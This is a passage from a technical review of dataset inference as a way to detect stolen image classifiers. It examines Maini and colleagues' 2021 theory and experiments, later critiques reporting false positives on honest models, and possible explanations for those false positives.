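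$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D\sigma^2/2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{2D}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{D}}{2\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

For $D = 900$ this is $\Phi(10.6)$, and the probability of an error is about $1.4 \times 10^{-26}$. The paper gives $10^{-26}$.

Dividing by $m$ wrongly treats the margins as independent, since they all use the same noise weights. If the suspect model trained on the private set, the variance of the difference is $3D\sigma^4$. Without the independence assumption, the error is closer to $10^{-24}$, which is still negligible.

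Maini and colleagues conclude that dataset inference, unlike membership inference, does not get harder as the training set grows. This holds when the owner uses every private sample. A larger training set reduces each example's influence on the model, but it also gives the owner more examples to average, and the two changes cancel.

### With only k samples revealed

An owner who follows the actual procedure reveals only $k$ private samples, and the cancellation fails. Averaging $k$ differences leaves a variance of $2mD\sigma^4/k$, and the probability of a correct verdict with the halfway threshold becomes

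$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right).$$

With $k = 50$, $D = 900$ and $m = 50{,}000$, this is $\Phi(0.335)$, or about 0.63, so the error rises from $10^{-26}$ to 37%.

The table extends the calculation to other values of $k$. The last column is for an owner who uses a t-test and accepts a 5% false positive rate. All of these figures follow from the 2021 paper's equations, but none appears in the paper.

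| Private samples revealed | Correct verdicts, halfway threshold | Stolen models flagged, t-test at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 9% |
| 50 | 63% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 91% |
| 2,400 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50,000 (all) | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The required $k$ grows in proportion to $m$. To keep the error of the halfway rule at 1%, an owner with 50,000 training examples would have to reveal about 2,400 of them, and an owner with a million about 48,000. So if the owner will reveal only a fixed number of samples, dataset inference becomes less reliable as the training set grows, just as membership inference does.

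The linear theory doesn't explain why Maini and colleagues usually needed only 10 to 50 private samples on real neural networks. For a t-test at the 1% level to succeed even half the time, the gap has to be about 1.1 standard deviations with ten samples in each group, or about 0.5 with 50. The gap in the linear example is 0.134. With 50,000 training examples, raising it to between 0.5 and 1.1 would take between 11,000 and 65,000 noise dimensions, but a CIFAR10 photograph has only 3,072 pixel values.

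Neural networks must therefore retain much more about each training example than the linear classifier does. Maini and colleagues argue that both dataset inference and membership inference become easier as a model gains parameters, which would make the linear classifier a hard case. In *Parameters or Privacy*, Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) later proved that vulnerability to membership inference rises with the number of parameters for linear regression on normally distributed data, when the model has more parameters than the training set can determine. They also found the same pattern in experiments on more complex, non-linear models.

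With some non-linear models, an attacker can tell whether a single example was in the training set. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (2024) analyses shallow networks whose outputs on training examples all have about the same magnitude, while outputs on fresh examples very probably have a different one. An attacker who knows that magnitude can check membership with one query. An attacker who doesn't, but knows that at least one of a handful of candidates was in the training set, can pick the candidate with the largest output. In the linear model, by contrast, the margins of training and fresh examples overlap almost completely. Neither result predicts how many samples the owner of an image classifier would need, and the evidence on that question is experimental.

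### The objection that honest linear models get flagged

Szyller and colleagues were the first to work out the dependence on $k$, and they drew a harsher conclusion from it. According to their Theorem 3.3, dataset inference wrongly flags independent linear models with high probability unless the owner reveals a large share of the private data. For an independent model, the difference between the two group averages is a random number centred on zero, and it exceeds the halfway threshold with probability

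$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right).$$

With $D = 10$, $k = 10{,}000$ and $m = 50{,}000$ the fraction is exactly 0.5, so the false positive probability is 0.309. The owner would have revealed a fifth of the training set and would still accuse nearly one honest developer in three. (An early version of the paper lost a factor of two and gave 0.159. The version that Szyller and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023 has the correct figure.)

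The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on two choices, the first of which is the threshold. A threshold halfway between the two expected values minimizes the sum of false positives and false negatives, so an owner who used it would treat a wrongful accusation as no worse than a missed theft. Szyller and colleagues use the same threshold that Maini and colleagues had already used to prove Theorem 3. In the actual test, however, the owner first fixes the false positive rate $\alpha$ and then runs a t-test.

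In the linear model, a t-test at the 5% level flags exactly 5% of independent models, whatever $k$, $D$ and $m$ are. An independent model's noise weights are fixed after training, and the private and public samples are fresh draws from the same distribution, independent of those weights. The margins on both sets therefore follow the same normal distribution. Weaker evidence makes theft harder to detect. With $D = 10$ and $k = 10{,}000$, the test would flag about 26% of stolen models and return "inconclusive" for the rest.

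This defence applies only to the t-test, and only when the private and public samples are exchangeable, as the linear model guarantees. For neural networks, Szyller and colleagues also give an argument and experiments that do not depend on the linear calculation.

### Does a large D ruin the classifier?

The other choice is $D = 10$. With $D = 900$ and the same $k$ and $m$, even the halfway threshold would produce only about one false positive in a million. Szyller and colleagues argue in Lemma 3.2 that such a large $D$ is unrealistic, because the noise would be so much larger than the signal that the owner's classifier would be useless.

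The model classifies a fresh input correctly when the signal term $m|u|^2$ outweighs whatever the noise happens to contribute. The noise contribution has a standard deviation of $\sigma^2\sqrt{mD}$, so the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m|u|^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{mD}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|u|^2}{\sigma^2}\sqrt{\frac{m}{D}}\right).$$

A larger $D$ lowers the accuracy, consistent with the lemma, but a stronger signal or more training data raises it. The lemma limits the signal by assuming that $|u|^2$ is at most $1/m$. This assumption is odd because it makes the signal in each photograph weaken as the owner collects more photographs. If $|u|^2$ equals $1/m$, the signal term stays at 1 however much data the owner uses, while the noise keeps growing, so more training data makes the classifier worse.

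Szyller and colleagues give an example with $m = 500$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.0625$, in which the accuracy is at most 0.9992 for $D = 10$ but at most 0.6241 for $D = 1{,}000$. A reader could easily take this to mean that the classifier works well with ten noise dimensions and fails with a thousand. But both numbers are upper bounds, and the first is a very loose one. With $|u|^2 = 1/m$, the largest value the assumption allows, the formula gives

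$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{0.0625\sqrt{500 \times 10}}\right) = \Phi(0.226) \approx 0.59$$

for $D = 10$, and 0.51 for $D = 1{,}000$. Even a single noise dimension would limit the accuracy to 0.76. In this example the classifier is poor for every $D$, because the signal is so weak.

With a signal of ordinary strength, $D = 900$ barely reduces accuracy. Suppose each of the 100 signal numbers in Maini and colleagues' example has size 0.1, a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise. Then $|u|^2 = 1$, and with 50,000 training examples the accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt{50{,}000/900}) = \Phi(7.45)$, or about one error in 20 trillion inputs. The margin gap doesn't depend on $u$, so it is the same as before. A linear classifier can therefore be almost perfectly accurate and still have a margin gap that the training set's owner could detect with a few thousand samples.

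The linear critique therefore establishes less than claimed, but its point about $k$ is correct. Theorem 3 gives no support to a test that reveals 50 samples out of 50,000.

### Copies made by extraction

The "stolen" model in Theorem 3 was trained on the private set itself. The theorem does not cover a thief who only queried the owner's model. Applying the same equations to that thief gives an awkward result, which neither paper mentions.

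If a thief sends fresh inputs to the accurate classifier above and gets back only labels, practically every label is correct. The thief then trains a linear copy on these pairs with the same one-pass method. The copy's noise weights are the sum of $y\,x_2$ over the thief's own inputs and contain nothing from the owner's examples. Under the linear theory, this copy is statistically identical to an independent model, so dataset inference should flag it no more often than it flags independent models.

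If the service returns the numerical value of $f(x)$ instead, the thief can solve for all 1,000 weights from 1,000 linearly independent queries, much as Tramèr and colleagues did with logistic regression. The copy then has the same gap as the original model.

In the linear model, then, whether extraction passes on the trace depends on what the service returns and how often its model makes mistakes. A less accurate model's labels would carry some of the trace, because the private noise would influence which inputs the model gets wrong. Neural networks have curved boundaries and may behave differently. But Maini and colleagues claim that every stolen copy contains knowledge from the private set. Their theorems don't support this for stolen copies in general, and for extracted copies the only evidence comes from experiments.

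## The 2021 experiments

To test dataset inference, Maini and colleagues trained an owner's model, copied it in six ways, and ran the test on the original, every copy and a model meant to be independent. All of these models were image classifiers of a kind commonly used by researchers in 2021, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of model.

The main experiments used CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. In each dataset, the 50,000 training photographs served as the private samples and the 10,000 test photographs served as the public ones. CIFAR10 has 5,000 training photographs per class, and CIFAR100 has 500.

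The owner's model was a wide residual network with 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic version. Earlier studies of membership inference used models trained on small subsets of the data to make them overfit. Maini and colleagues used the complete training sets and applied dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training. These choices made the test harder to pass and the experiments closer to a real dispute.

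### The six thefts

- Distillation with the private data: the thief has the owner's photographs and can query the owner's model. The thief trains a smaller network to reproduce the model's full outputs, meaning a probability for every class, on those photographs.
- New architecture: the thief has the photographs and their labels, and trains a different kind of network on them from scratch.
- Fine-tuning: the thief has the owner's model and trains all its layers a little further on 500,000 unlabelled images from another collection. The labels are the owner's model's own predictions.
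- Data-free distillation: the thief has the model but no photographs. The thief generates synthetic images on which the copy and the original disagree as much as possible, then trains the copy to match the original on them.
- Extraction from labels: the thief can only send queries. The thief sends the same 500,000 images to the owner's model and trains a copy on the labels that come back.
- Extraction from full outputs: this works in the same way, except that the service returns a probability for every class.

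The thief's network was usually smaller than the owner's. On CIFAR10, a typical copy had 16 layers and a tenth of the original's width.

### Results with ten private samples

The table gives the gap for each model, with the p-value in brackets. On SVHN, a collection of house numbers cut from Google Street View photographs, Maini and colleagues used only Blind Walk.

| Suspect model | Blind Walk, CIFAR10 | Blind Walk, CIFAR100 | Blind Walk, SVHN | MinGD, CIFAR10 | MinGD, CIFAR100 |
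|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own model | 1.823 ($10^{-42}$) | 1.967 ($10^{-44}$) | 0.950 ($10^{-8}$) | 0.838 ($10^{-4}$) | 1.219 ($10^{-16}$) |
| Distillation with the data | 0.778 ($10^{-5}$) | 1.098 ($10^{-5}$) | 0.537 ($10^{-3}$) | 0.586 ($10^{-4}$) | 0.362 ($10^{-2}$) |
| New architecture | 1.400 ($10^{-10}$) | 1.471 ($10^{-14}$) | 0.450 ($10^{-2}$) | 0.645 ($10^{-4}$) | 1.016 ($10^{-6}$) |
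| Fine-tuning | 1.839 ($10^{-27}$) | 1.423 ($10^{-10}$) | 0.581 ($10^{-4}$) | 0.832 ($10^{-5}$) | 1.047 ($10^{-7}$) |
| Data-free distillation | 0.406 ($10^{-2}$) | 0.405 ($10^{-2}$) | 0.512 ($10^{-3}$) | 0.371 ($10^{-2}$) | 0.466 ($10^{-2}$) |
| Extraction from labels | 1.006 ($10^{-4}$) | 0.107 ($10^{-1}$) | 0.513 ($10^{-3}$) | 0.475 ($10^{-3}$) | 0.270 ($10^{-2}$) |
| Extraction from full outputs | 1.048 ($10^{-4}$) | 0.184 ($10^{-1}$) | 0.515 ($10^{-2}$) | 0.563 ($10^{-3}$) | 0.385 ($10^{-2}$) |
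| Independent model | −0.397 (0.675) | −1.793 (1) | −0.322 ($10^{-1}$) | 0.103 (1) | −0.242 (0.545) |

Maini and colleagues seem to have rounded most of the p-values to a power of ten, so a reported $10^{-2}$ may be anything from about 0.003 to 0.03. Rounding would also explain why the independent CIFAR10 model has a p-value of 1 under MinGD even though its gap is positive, which should give a value below 0.5.

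On the two CIFAR collections, MinGD would flag all 12 copies at a 5% threshold. Blind Walk would flag all but the two extracted copies of the CIFAR100 model. No independent model has a p-value close to the threshold, except perhaps the one on SVHN, whose p-value has the same order of magnitude as those of the two copies Blind Walk would miss.

The smallest p-values are not reliable as exact figures, because a single extreme draw can dominate the harmonic mean. One p-value of $10^{-44}$ among the 100 is enough to produce a pooled value of $10^{-42}$. The evidence from the owner's own model is still overwhelming. If the scores run from −1 to 1, even the widest scatter compatible with a gap of 1.823 would give a p-value of about $10^{-8}$ with ten samples.

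### Why some copies are easier to detect

A fine-tuned copy starts with all of the owner's parameters, and so with the whole margin gap. Fine-tuning did not shrink this gap on CIFAR10, where it was 1.839 for the copy and 1.823 for the original. Maini and colleagues contrast this with watermarks, which fine-tuning often removes.

However, the experiment was an easy case for dataset inference. The extra training lasted only five passes through the images, and the labels came from the owner's model, so the copy was trained to keep behaving like the original. A thief who fine-tuned the model on a new dataset with labels from elsewhere would probably weaken the trace more, but the experiments didn't test this.

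Training a new architecture on the private photographs also leaves a large gap, because training pushes the new model's boundary away from them. Distillation on those photographs leaves a smaller gap, probably because a distilled copy learns to reproduce the original's probabilities, say 90% cat and 8% dog, so training stops pushing the boundary away once the copy is as confident as the original. The small network used for the CIFAR10 copy may also have had less capacity to memorise the photographs.

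In data-free distillation, the copy learns to match the original on synthetic images and never processes a real photograph, so its boundary near real photographs may differ in detail. With Blind Walk, the copy's gap on the CIFAR collections was a fifth to a quarter of the original's. Maini and colleagues introduced this form of theft to evade dataset inference and considered it their strongest adversary, but the p-value was still about $10^{-2}$.

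An extracted copy learns from real images, but not from the private ones. It learns the shape of the owner's decision boundary around the thief's images, and the private images may lie elsewhere. Maini and colleagues argue that a thief who only uses the owner's model to label a dataset gains much less private knowledge than one who distils the model. They add that label extraction and data-free distillation need the most queries and so cost the thief the most.

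This does not explain why Blind Walk found a gap of about 1.0 in the extracted CIFAR10 copies and less than 0.2 in the CIFAR100 ones. The thief's images may be part of the reason. Maini and colleagues used the 500,000 images closest to CIFAR10 to extract both sets of copies, so many of the 100 classes in CIFAR100 may have had few suitable examples. The CIFAR100 copies may then have been poor imitations, which would carry a weaker trace and be worth less to a thief. The paper gives no accuracy for any of the CIFAR copies, so readers cannot tell whether the two copies the test missed were good enough to be worth stealing.

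### Does extraction really pass on a trace?

In the linear theory, a copy made from an accurate model's labels has no trace of the private data, while a copy made from its numerical outputs keeps the full trace. The neural networks, however, showed little difference between the two methods. On CIFAR10 the Blind Walk gap was 1.006 for extraction from labels and 1.048 from full outputs, and on SVHN the two gaps were practically identical.

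The best evidence that the trace comes from the owner's model is a comparison between two SVHN experiments, though Maini and colleagues don't make this comparison. SVHN includes a set of "extra" photographs besides its training and test sets. In the extraction experiment, the thief used the owner's model to label 50,000 of the extra photographs and trained a copy on them. The copy's gap was 0.513. In another experiment, a competitor trained a model on the extra photographs without any help from the owner, and its gap was −0.172. Both models learned from the same source of photographs, so the owner's labels may have caused the difference between the gaps.

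The comparison is loose because the two models may also have differed in architecture, training time and number of photographs. And if the owner's model was accurate, nearly all its labels matched the correct ones, so it is hard to see how they could have carried so much information about the private set.

Another SVHN result is even harder to explain. Maini and colleagues sent the owner's model images of random noise and trained a copy on its answers. This copy classified 90.2% of the test photographs correctly and had a gap of 0.475, with a p-value of about $10^{-2}$. The new-architecture copy, which had trained on the owner's actual photographs, had a gap of only 0.450. If the gap measured how well a model remembers individual photographs, it should have been much larger for the new-architecture copy. Maini and colleagues present the first result as a sign that the test works with random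 queries, and don't comment on the second. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, copies trained with random queries did no better than always guessing the most common class.

### How many samples the owner must reveal

For most of the thefts, the p-value fell below 1% before the owner revealed 50 private samples, often after only 20 to 40. Maini and colleagues give the limit as 60 in their plain-language account. Detecting extraction from full outputs on CIFAR100 took 40 samples with Blind Walk and 20 with MinGD.

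The figure of 40 roughly agrees with the result for ten samples. If the gap and the scatter stay the same, $t$ grows with the square root of $k$. A p-value of 0.1 with ten samples in each group corresponds to a $t$ of about 1.33, and a p-value of 0.01 requires about 2.39. The owner therefore needs

$$10 \times \left(\frac{2.39}{1.33}\right)^2 \approx 32$$

private samples. So the two extracted CIFAR100 copies were not undetectable, and ten samples were simply too few.

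Once each image had ten distance measurements, adding new images helped the owner much more than measuring more distances per image. However, Maini and colleagues note that the data-free copy did not follow this pattern consistently.

A simplified calculation shows why extra walks soon stop helping. Suppose that photographs differ from one another with variance $a^2$, and that repeated walks from the same photograph differ with variance $b^2$. With $k$ photographs and $r$ walks from each, the variance of the average is

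$$\frac{a^2 + b^2/r}{k}.$$

More walks reduce only the second term. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, going from 10 walks to 30 lowers the variance by about 6%. Testing three times as many photographs with 10 walks each takes the same number of queries as using 30 walks, but lowers the variance by two thirds.

### When the thief uses only part of the data

A competitor might add some of the owner's photographs to its own dataset. Maini and colleagues simulated this on SVHN by training models on the extra photographs plus various fractions of the owner's training set. The results with ten private samples were as follows.

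| Share of the owner's data used | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.172 | 0.308 |
| 30% | 0.499 | 0.0079 |
| 50% | 0.514 | 0.0058 |
| 70% | 0.576 | 0.0025 |
| 100% | 0.566 | 0.0035 |

(The p-value of 0.308 looks too low for a negative gap, which should give more than 0.5 in a single t-test. Pooling 100 tests by their harmonic mean can easily produce such a figure.)

The test would have flagged every model at the 1% significance level except the one with none of the owner's data, for which it returned "inconclusive". That model's p-value also rose as the owner revealed more samples, as it should for a model with no positive gap.

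The gap jumps between 0% and 30% overlap, then hardly grows, and even falls slightly at the end, although Maini and colleagues describe it as increasing with the overlap. In linear theory, if the thief used 30% of the private set and the owner reveals random samples from the whole set, the gap should be 30% of its full size, because only 30% of those samples will have the extra margin. In the experiment, the gap at 30% overlap was 88% of its full size.

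One possible explanation is that the revealed samples came mainly from the part the thief used. The paper doesn't specify how they were chosen. Another explanation is that training on some of the owner's photographs also enlarges the margins of the rest, because they resemble each other. In either case, an owner can't use the size of the gap to estimate how much data a thief took. The experiment also didn't include any share between 0% and 30%, so the smallest theft the test can detect is unknown.

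### ImageNet

Maini and colleagues did not try extraction on ImageNet, because copying a model of that size took too many queries at the time. Instead, they used three models that other people had trained on the ImageNet training set. They treated one, a wide residual network with 50 layers, as the owner's, and the other two, AlexNet and Inception V3, as models trained on stolen data. With ten private samples and Blind Walk, the gap was 1.868 for the owner's model ($p$ about $10^{-34}$), 0.790 for AlexNet ($10^{-3}$) and 1.085 for Inception V3 ($10^{-5}$).

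This experiment is the paper's best evidence that a scorer works on models very different from the one it was trained on, since AlexNet and Inception V3 have their own architectures and their developers trained them separately. It also shows that a model can have a measurable margin gap even when its training set is far larger than CIFAR10. But the test detected shared training data, not theft, because the developers had all used the same public collection. The experiment included no independent model, so it doesn't show how the test would have classified one.

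### Too few honest models

The results include one independent model as a control for each of CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and SVHN. The SVHN model with 0% overlap is a fourth independent model, unless it is the SVHN control itself. The paper describes the controls only as models trained on their own private or separate data. The instructions that Maini and colleagues published with their code list a single "independent" training mode and don't name its data either.

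The CIFAR100 control's result is suspicious in itself. A model trained on neither the private nor the public samples should have a gap near zero, but this one had a gap of −1.793, close in size to the owner's model's 1.967 but with the opposite sign. This fits the later finding that the CIFAR controls had been trained on the public samples. When Szyller and colleagues retrained these controls, the new versions reached only 64% accuracy on CIFAR10 and 51% on CIFAR100, so the controls were also weaker than a serious competitor's model would be.

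For SVHN, the model with 0% overlap is a better control because its training photographs came from the extra set rather than the test set. The other SVHN control's training data are unclear.

Maini and colleagues write in a footnote that the test would be convincing even without a control, and that they included one only for contrast. This is true if the private and public samples are exchangeable, but the owner needs to check that they are, and the obvious way is to run the test on models known not to be stolen. The 100 repeated draws can't replace that check, because they change only which photographs are used to test the same suspect model.

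Even if all four controls were sound, they would be far too few to confirm a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 53%, tests of four honest models would still produce no false positives about 5% of the time ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, Maini and colleagues would have needed to test 299 honest models without a false positive.

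## Honest models reported as stolen, 2021 to 2023

Researchers can check whether dataset inference wrongly reports an honest competitor's model as stolen by dividing one collection of photographs at random between two parties, each of which trains a model on its own share. They then test one party's model as if the other party suspected theft. Two groups did this with CIFAR10's 50,000 training photographs, and in both cases dataset inference reported the honest models as stolen.

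Both groups blamed the false reports on the similarity between models that train on similar data. Similarity alone can't explain them, because the test compares one model's margins on two sets of samples. A likelier cause is a difference between the private and public samples, or in how the code handled them, but neither group identified one.

### Two experiments with divided data

Li, Zhu and colleagues published the first of these results in *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (2021). They split the photographs into two non-overlapping sets and trained a ResNet-18 on one and a VGG-19 on the other (both are standard image classifier designs). They trained a second VGG-19 on a noisy version of the first VGG's photographs. They then used dataset inference to test whether either VGG was stolen from the ResNet's owner, and whether the ResNet was stolen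 from the first VGG's owner.

| Suspect model | Owner's model | Suspect's accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | ResNet | 87.7% | $10^{-5}$ |
| VGG trained on noisy photographs | ResNet | 85.0% | $10^{-4}$ |
| ResNet | VGG | 88.0% | $10^{-7}$ |

No suspect model was trained on the owner's photographs or had the same architecture as the owner's model, but an owner using a 1% threshold would have accused all three developers.

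Szyller and colleagues stayed closer to the 2021 experiments, using the original code, architectures and training procedure and changing only the data. The owner and the competitor each received 25,000 of the CIFAR10 training photographs, and the test photographs served as public samples. They measured margins with Blind Walk, revealed ten private samples, and averaged the results over five runs. They repeated the experiment with CIFAR100. For comparison, they trained a model on the public samples, as in 2021.

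| Suspect model | CIFAR10 accuracy | CIFAR10 gap (p-value) | CIFAR100 accuracy | CIFAR100 gap (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own model | 87% | 1.62 ($10^{-18}$) | 65% | 1.80 ($10^{-30}$) |
| Honest competitor | 87% | 1.14 ($10^{-8}$) | 66% | 0.32 ($10^{-2}$) |
| Model trained on the public samples | 64% | −0.29 (0.46) | 51% | −0.37 (0.67) |

The honest competitor's model was as accurate as the owner's, which makes it a realistic rival. The evidence against it grew as the owner revealed more samples, with the p-value trending downward up to the 100 samples that Szyller and colleagues tried. There would have been no such trend if the model's margins had not differed between private and public samples.

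The CIFAR100 result looks borderline only because the owner revealed so few samples. In a single t-test with ten samples per group, a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a $t$ of about 2.55. With 50 samples per group and the same gap and scatter, $t$ would be about 5.7 and the p-value below one in ten million. (The harmonic mean may make the starting value look somewhat stronger than it is, but the trend would be the same.)

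### Why the 2021 controls raised no alarm

The honest CIFAR models of 2021 were trained on the public samples, unlike a real competitor's model. Szyller and colleagues object that the same samples were also used to train the scorer, and that this double use probably makes the test look more effective than it is.

Training on the public samples pushes the gap down, and a one-sided test never flags a negative gap. The control's gap of −0.29 on CIFAR10 doesn't show that the two groups of photographs are alike, because a difference between them could have pushed the gap up by about 1.1 while training on the public samples pushed it down by slightly more.

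Li and colleagues also report an honest CIFAR10 model that the test did not flag. In their main comparison, its p-value was 1.00, but they don't say what data it was trained on. All seven p-values for dataset inference on CIFAR10 in that comparison match, to the nearest power of ten, those that Maini and colleagues published for MinGD. The honest model may therefore be the 2021 control or a close imitation of it. A similar control on a 20-class subset of ImageNet had a p-value of 0.98, and they don't describe its training data either.

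### The explanation from similar models

Li and colleagues argue that dataset inference tacitly assumes that only a stolen model will have learned the features of the private data. The assumption is false, because two models trained on different photographs of cats will learn much the same features. They suggest that the noisy VGG had a weaker p-value than the ordinary one because noise made its training data less like the owner's. The evidence for this is thin, because the p-values differed by a factor of ten between just two individual models, and in Szyller and colleagues' experiment the standard deviation of the p-value between runs was as large as the p-value itself.

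Szyller and colleagues turn the similarity argument into a theorem about neural networks. Unlike their linear calculation, it is meant to hold however many samples the owner reveals. They define the margin as the model's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class:

$$p(f, x) = f(x)[y] - \max_{j \neq y} f(x)[j].$$

Theorem 3.4 concerns an owner's model $f_V$ and an independent model $f_I$ with the same structure, trained on different datasets from the same distribution. For any positive number $\epsilon$, the theorem states that with probability at least one half,

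$$\left|E\left[p(f_V, x) - p(f_I, x)\right]\right| \leq \epsilon.$$

Szyller and colleagues conclude that dataset inference will produce false positives with probability at least one half, because it "works by distinguishing the difference of margins for two models". The proof has four steps:

1. Treat both trained models as copies of one reference model, each with a small amount of random noise added to its parameters.
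2. Choose the noise so small that, with probability at least $1/\sqrt{2}$, it changes no output of the model by more than $\epsilon/4$. This step uses a bound that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro published in 2018 on how far a network's output can move when its parameters move a little.
3. A margin is the difference between two outputs, so it changes by at most $\epsilon/2$.
4. Both models stay within this limit with probability at least $1/\sqrt{2} \times 1/\sqrt{2} = 1/2$, and then their margins differ by at most $\epsilon$.

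The proof's weak point is its first step, which treats the two networks as slightly noisy copies of one reference model. Adding small noise to a model is a standard way to prove how well a network generalises, but it doesn't describe how training works. Two networks that start from different random parameters usually end up with very different ones, so the proof assumes the similarity it is supposed to establish. It also doesn't use either model's training data, although that is the only thing that distinguishes an honest model from a stolen one here.

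### Similar models would hide theft

Even if Theorem 3.4 were true, false positives would not follow from it. Dataset inference never compares the margins of the owner's model with those of the suspect model. It measures private and public samples on the suspect model alone. If $M(f, S)$ is the average margin of model $f$ on a set of samples $S$, the test looks for a positive value of

$$G(f) = M(f, \text{private}) - M(f, \text{public}).$$

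Suppose the two models' average margins agree to within $\epsilon$ on both sets. Then $G(f_V)$ and $G(f_I)$ differ by at most $2\epsilon$, so the difference in average margin between private and public samples is nearly the same for the owner's model and the honest one.

If the two groups of samples are exchangeable, the honest model's difference in margins between them is zero on average, because it trained on neither group. The owner's model and any copy of it must then show almost no difference either. The test would miss thefts, but it would flag honest models no more often than its threshold allows.

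The honest model can show a large difference in margins only if the private samples already differ from the public ones in a way that affects the margins of photographs the model wasn't trained on. The false positive then comes from that difference between the samples, and the similarity between the models means only that it affects both.

Szyller and colleagues also cite a generalisation bound, which limits how much the share of samples with small margins can differ between a model's training set and fresh data. They think the bound contradicts the idea behind dataset inference. But if it were tight enough to matter, it would shrink this difference in the owner's model, and dataset inference would again miss thefts.

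The experiments don't fit the theorem well. On CIFAR100, the gap was 1.80 for the owner's model and 0.32 for the honest model. These gaps are in the scorer's output, not in raw margins, but one would not expect them to differ this much if the two models had nearly identical margins.

### How exchangeable samples limit false positives

The limit on false positives follows from an argument about shuffling. Suppose the competitor has never used any of 20 photographs, of which ten are private and ten public. The competitor's model and the scorer give each photograph one score, which doesn't depend on its group. If the samples are exchangeable, all 184,756 ways of dividing the photographs into two groups of ten are equally likely. The actual division therefore has a 1% chance of being among the 1% with the strongest apparent evidence of theft.

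So an owner who uses a threshold of $\alpha$ will wrongly flag about a fraction $\alpha$ of independent models, however similar those models are to the owner's and however badly the scorer works. Revealing more samples doesn't change this rate. The rate is approximate because the t-test is an approximation and the uncorrected harmonic mean is slightly lenient, but neither flaw could make the test flag nearly every honest model.

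The argument also requires the owner to test photographs that were not used to train the scorer. A flexible scorer might memorise which margin vectors belonged to private samples. A photograph that is unusually far from one model's boundary is often far from another's too, so the scorer could apply the memorised labels to an honest model's margins.

Maini and colleagues assume exchangeability in their proof of Theorem 3, meaning that an honest model's margins on the owner's private data have the same distribution as its margins on public data. The theorem therefore protects honest developers only if this assumption holds. The experiments of Szyller and colleagues show that the assumption failed, rather than refuting the theorem itself.

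The results strongly suggest that the private and public samples were not exchangeable, although neither group of critics puts it this way. Over five runs, the honest CIFAR10 model had an average gap of 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the samples had been exchangeable, the five gaps should have scattered around zero. The competitor trained on neither the owner's photographs nor the public ones, so something other than training must have distinguished the two sets.

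The scorer can amplify such a difference. It trains on the owner's model, where the private samples differ from the public ones because the model has trained on them, and perhaps also because the photographs themselves differ in some respect. The scorer's training doesn't separate these two causes. An honest model hasn't trained on the private samples, so the first cause is absent, but any other difference the scorer has learned to detect may remain.

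### Two repairs that failed

Szyller and colleagues suspected the scorer was at fault and tried two changes on CIFAR10. The scorer might have overfitted to the public samples and so failed to treat other photographs as unfamiliar, so they first added 10,000 of the competitor's photographs to the public side of its training data. The honest model's gap fell from 1.14 to 0.83, but its p-value also fell, to about $10^{-11}$.

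They then replaced the two-layer scorer with a four-layer network trained with dropout, in case the original was too simple. The gap was 0.84 and the p-value about $10^{-7}$. They concluded that margins of models trained on the same distribution are hard to tell apart, and left preventing false positives as an open problem.

Both changes affected how the scorer was built, but the test still compared CIFAR10 training photographs with CIFAR10 test photographs. If those groups differed, a better scorer might have detected the difference just as reliably. Adding the competitor's photographs should have helped a little, because they came from the same collection as the private samples and the owner's model had not trained on them. The gap shrank, but it shrank about as much with the larger scorer, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

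### What might have differed

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the cause may be a mix-up over which photographs to measure. Their appendix describes measuring each model's margins on its own training photographs. The test requires measuring the suspect model's margins on the owner's photographs, which the appendix doesn't mention. The description may be incomplete. But the noisy VGG's margins on its own training photographs were not needed to train either of the two scorers, and they have no obvious use except in the test. If the test did use them, it compared the suspect's own training examples with public samples, and any honest model would have shown a gap.

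That mistake doesn't seem to explain Szyller and colleagues' results. They state that the owner measures private samples on the suspect model. If they had accidentally used the competitor's training photographs instead, the honest CIFAR100 model should have had a gap close to the owner's 1.80, but its gap was only 0.32. An accidental overlap between the two halves is also unlikely, because it should have affected both datasets about equally.

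A natural difference between CIFAR10's training and test photographs is possible but would be surprising, because the dataset's makers chose the test photographs at random from each class. Near-duplicates are another possible explanation for the gap. If a photograph in the owner's half is almost identical to one in the competitor's half, the competitor's training will enlarge the margins of both. However, if scores run from −1 to 1, a near-duplicate can lower a private sample's score by at most 2, so at least 57% of the private samples would need one in the competitor's half to produce a gap of 1.14. The known near-duplicates between CIFAR's training and test sets would instead narrow the gap, because they would enlarge the margins of public samples.

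Another remaining possible explanation for honest models being reported as stolen is that the measuring code handled the two groups of photographs differently. Developers commonly crop and flip training photographs at random, to give the model more variety, and leave test photographs unaltered. Li and colleagues did this when training their models. If the measuring code treats private samples as training photographs and public samples as test photographs, it may alter only the private samples. The two groups would then differ on every model, stolen or honest. Neither paper reports that this happened.

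It might also explain why CIFAR10 had the larger false gap. The scorer relies on whatever best separates the two groups on the owner's model. On CIFAR100, the owner's model mislabels about a third of the test photographs, and a Blind Walk from a mislabelled photograph ends at zero steps, so the effect of training is easy to detect. On CIFAR10, the owner's model mislabels only 13%, so the scorer may depend more on other differences.

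An experiment with three sets of photographs could settle much of this. The owner would train a model on the first set, the competitor would train an honest model on the second, and the third would provide the public samples. All three would be drawn at random from the CIFAR10 training photographs and loaded in the same way. If the honest model's gap fell to zero, the gap seen before came from the earlier public samples or their handling. If it didn't, the next explanation to test would be that the scorer had memorised individual photographs. Neither group reports such a test.

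### The SVHN split

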